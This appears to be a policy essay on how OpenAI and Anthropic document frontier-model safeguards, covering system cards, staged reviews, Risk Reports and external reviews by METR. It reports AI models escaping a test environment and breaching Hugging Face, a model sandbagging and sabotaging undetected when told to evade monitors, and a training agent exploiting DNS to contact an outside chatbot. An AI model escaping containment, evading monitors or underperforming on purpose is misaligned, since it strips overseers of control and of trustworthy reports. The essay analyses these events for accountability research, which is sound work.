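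OpenAI appears never to have published a separate document called a Safeguards Report. Since ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it has instead published sections on safeguards in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. The hardest case so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026 as its first model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

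According to OpenAI, severe harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised actions by the model itself. Against malicious users, it relied on trained refusals, classifiers, later detection of misuse, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI does not give a figure for all the safeguards combined, though that would be more informative about what an attacker faces.

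To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI drew on an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff took the hardest tasks from that test and added "honeypots", which tempted the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. In a simulation of the original setting, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards pursued the honeypots in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence about a temptation OpenAI already knew of, but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a broader test, which simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

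OpenAI also used outside testers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. AISI also evaluated how easily people can monitor the model, and outsiders took part in the jailbreak testing. However, under its policy, OpenAI promises outside tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and if good testers are available.

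OpenAI also reports in the launch summary that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. This weakens the claim about oversight, because OpenAI's own example of a good test for that claim is whether monitors catch an agent trying to evade them. The case for Astra therefore depends more on evidence that it would not try to do so. OpenAI acknowledges the trend toward models that are harder to monitor and describes alignment as its primary protection.

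Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch summary estimates the remaining risk. On September 1, OpenAI published its conclusion that the risk was sufficiently low while still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. Two days later, it released the model and reported that it had performed new rounds of red-teaming.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

By then OpenAI had decided its policy needed to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and had promised to halt further development at that level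 until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until August 28, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It announced the new requirements in blog posts.

The July breach exposed a gap in OpenAI's Safeguards Report. OpenAI designed the report to support a decision about a particular deployment, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that it did not plan to release. Even a good report on the next public release would therefore not have helped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), citing a briefing by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the research model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

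OpenAI wants to require the argument earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and feedback.) Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practice when it published the paper. Requiring documentation earlier partly meets safety engineers' objection that a safety case should accompany a system throughout development.

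On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so alignment, classifiers and monitoring matter more. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

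An incident on September 20 shows why response speed matters to such a case. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, it had told staff to pause activity if they could not dismiss an alert about a critical security boundary within 30 minutes. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not shorten the time people take to give that order, which probably caused most of the delay in September.

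OpenAI still seems to produce the substance of Safeguards Reports alongside these reviews, though not visibly under that name. It appears not to have replaced version 2 yet. October's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still has a section on "trust-based access", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before the staged reviews, has sections on threats and safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff still compile a separate report for the SAG.

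OpenAI also has legal reasons to keep writing something similar. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice, commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The four required contents of the Safeguards Report do not include such conditions.

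## Do these reports make the companies more accountable?

A safety report makes a company accountable only if employees can challenge it, outsiders can check it, and there are consequences if it turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's rules on all three have changed a lot since it introduced the Safeguards Report.

### What employees can challenge

Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to share summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports with staff, and employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously. A summary might be enough for an employee to notice a false claim about a system they work on, but it is less useful for finding a weak inference, since most of the reasoning and test results are in the full report.

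Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that executives had approved a report without seeing the internal comments, but would not judge whether they were right to approve it. Anthropic does not mention a completed review on its policy page, which was last updated in May 2026. One may still exist, because Anthropic did not promise in the policy to publish the results.

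The same page does give the results of Anthropic's own 2024 review of its first year under version 1.0. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason before answering, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but it responded in part by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed testing.

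In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) expanded employees' access by committing the company to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Employees can take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and complaints about the RSO also go to a member of the Board. These routes matter because the RSO helps decide whether to approve the reports.

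Anthropic has since narrowed access. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, at least 200 employees receive the complete report and the rest of the cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is important for assessing risk but too sensitive to share across a growing company. Two hundred readers are still far too many for a handful of executives to ignore easily, although Anthropic does not say in the policy how it chooses them.

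### What outsiders could check in 2025

Anthropic's May 2025 Safeguards Report went well beyond the summary the company had promised the public, but Anthropic did not publish its support for two of the seven deployment criteria.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this material. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The first reason is especially strong for biological weapons. A detailed threat model has to identify the steps at which a novice would fail without help, and a novice could use that information. A full description of the classifier guards could also help people get past them.

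These reasons do not justify every omission, though. For example, an attacker would learn little from the missing figures on pre-launch red-teaming, such as how many people took part.

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Version 2.0 did not require such a review for Safeguards Reports.

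Some objections are to Anthropic's policy, and others are to the report. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard, and that objection would stand even if the company had proved that it met the standard. The small experiment with jailbroken models is a weakness of the report, and a better policy would not have made it more informative. Publishing more of a report helps outsiders find weaknesses in the report, but it gives them no say over the standard.

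### Why Anthropic replaced the format

Version 3.0 no longer requires Anthropic to write a Safeguards Report. The term appears only in the changelog's description of version 2.0. Anthropic also dropped the yearly re-approval of the ASL-3 safeguards, three months before the May 2026 deadline for the first one.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all of its public models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, what protections it has, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and disclose notable departures from the practices in its previous report.

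The Risk Report is broader than a Safeguards Report but has less room for the safeguards themselves. In the February 2026 report, about eight of roughly one hundred pages cover the ASL-3 protections and the risks from models under them, and a short appendix covers security. The new policy has no equivalent of the eleven criteria. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, and outlines what that argument would probably require.

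The larger change is in what happens if the case fails. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to restrict deployment. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the RSO can approve a Risk Report that finds a high level of risk and continue, as long as they explain why. If their justification depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the Board and the LTBT must both approve the report, a vote they did not have before.

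Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically accelerate research, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

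Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might if competitors did not make similar promises.

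*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds another of the company's reasons. When crossing a threshold would trigger very costly protections or a pause, a company has an incentive not to say that it has crossed one. Anthropic had been close to such a decision. On February 10, it wrote that ruling out the lower of its two thresholds for AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold, and with it the obligation to make that case. The public probably lost little analysis, because Anthropic was already publishing reports on sabotage by its models, and Risk Reports continue them.

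Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They value the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why Anthropic chose to proceed.

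Williams and Freund also have substantial worries. The promise to pause made it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate protections, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. Other companies might also weaken their promises without adding Risk Reports. As an easy improvement, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the Board to approve deploying models above a certain level of capability.

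The argument from honesty is persuasive, since an unreliable promise can be worse than none. However, the new policy does not remove the incentive to stay below a threshold, because some of Anthropic's duties depend on its judgements about itself. If it declares a model highly capable, it may have to submit its report to outside review. If it declares the industry's risk high and relies on comparisons with competitors, it needs two more approvals.

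### Outside review in practice

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully assess its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the LTBT can each decide that the redactions go that far.

The rules for the review are demanding. Reviewers need relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and good reasons to be candid. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also have to judge whether the redactions are reasonable. However, Anthropic may wait until its executives have approved a report before sharing it with reviewers, and it asks for their comments within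 30 days of sharing it. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the Board and the LTBT consider a report.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the LTBT the power to request an external review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even when the two conditions do not hold. Anthropic now needs the LTBT's approval for the choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the LTBT, and the LTBT receives regular briefings. Version 3.4 added a duty to disclose every redaction in the public report and allowed Anthropic to divide a review among several outside specialists. When the August 2026 Risk Report came out, the LTBT had not requested a review. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the LTBT should request one next time.

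METR has reviewed parts of the reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It also cited its own findings that surveys like the one Anthropic relied on rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood in April and another that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. The criticism therefore seems to have had some effect on the text.

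Reviewers' access and terms have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their work for METR only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and they did not change any conclusions during its checks. But a veto conflicts with the policy's promise that reviewers may publish their concerns, so this was probably not a full external review under the policy. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

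METR had much better access for its next review. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data on how far AI was accelerating its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

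The disagreement was over a small difference in wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

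Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out the doubt about that estimate. The doubt mattered because the policy sets its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of progress. If METR had that threshold in mind, the same judgement also helped determine whether Anthropic had to obtain a full external review. An outsider with only the public report could not have noticed the omission.

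The public still has to take much of METR's analysis on trust. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to rely on a single reviewer's reading.

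Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft section on misalignment, The Next Web reported. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented or left out anything. The review, which took 24 minutes, was largely favourable, but it criticised part of the section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in assessing the risk from Claude models, as the review acknowledged. Still, the public learned from the review about a redaction whose importance would otherwise have been hard to see.

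### What happens when a report is wrong?

The failure to apply the biological guards to contractors' chats is a useful test, because it undermined a Risk Report that Anthropic had already published. A setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, so nobody could find the dangerous chats later without going back to the raw transcripts. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors responsible for vetting them often didn't screen them adequately.

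After Anthropic found the problem in April 2026, it used another model to search the transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August, Anthropic published the details and raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It conceded that the February report had not considered these platforms, and that finding this gap made it more likely that other gaps existed.

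Regular reporting helped here because each Risk Report must describe departures from earlier practice, so Anthropic had to revisit its old assessment. But the February report had missed a gap that was by then about nine months old. A reviewer who read only that report would probably have missed it too, since the mistake was in what Anthropic believed about its own systems. To find it, someone would have had to test whether the guards were running. METR's reviews of the February and August reports covered automated research and misalignment, not the section on biological weapons, which took over the subject of the Safeguards Report.

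Anthropic's policy requires the company to investigate substantiated breaches, correct them and tell the Board about any that pose a material safety risk, but it sets no penalty. Anthropic can also change the rules. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable groups to make them. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed it to cover models that can replace the scarce experts those groups would otherwise need. In August, Anthropic reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give such groups significant help, so they might well have crossed the old one. The company says the revision better reflects the threat that concerns it, and that may be right.

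Mowshowitz finds the new wording reasonable as a description of the main threat but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He no longer takes companies' thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about which models to release. He would still like them to honour their thresholds even when doing so is burdensome and seems unnecessary, because committing in advance is meant to guard against rationalisation under pressure.

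Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst information. He could use the report to dispute whether Anthropic's list of threats was complete. He also doubted its assurance that monitoring would catch misbehaving models, because Anthropic had failed to notice its models' unintended internet access during tests. But he found many of the detailed claims hard to evaluate from outside, including those about how Anthropic trains its models.

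Some of these disclosures are no longer entirely voluntary. California's AI law, SB 53, requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice calls for Safety and Security Reports. Williams and Freund consider the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what both call for. However, Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents, and its promises about Risk Reports remain voluntary.
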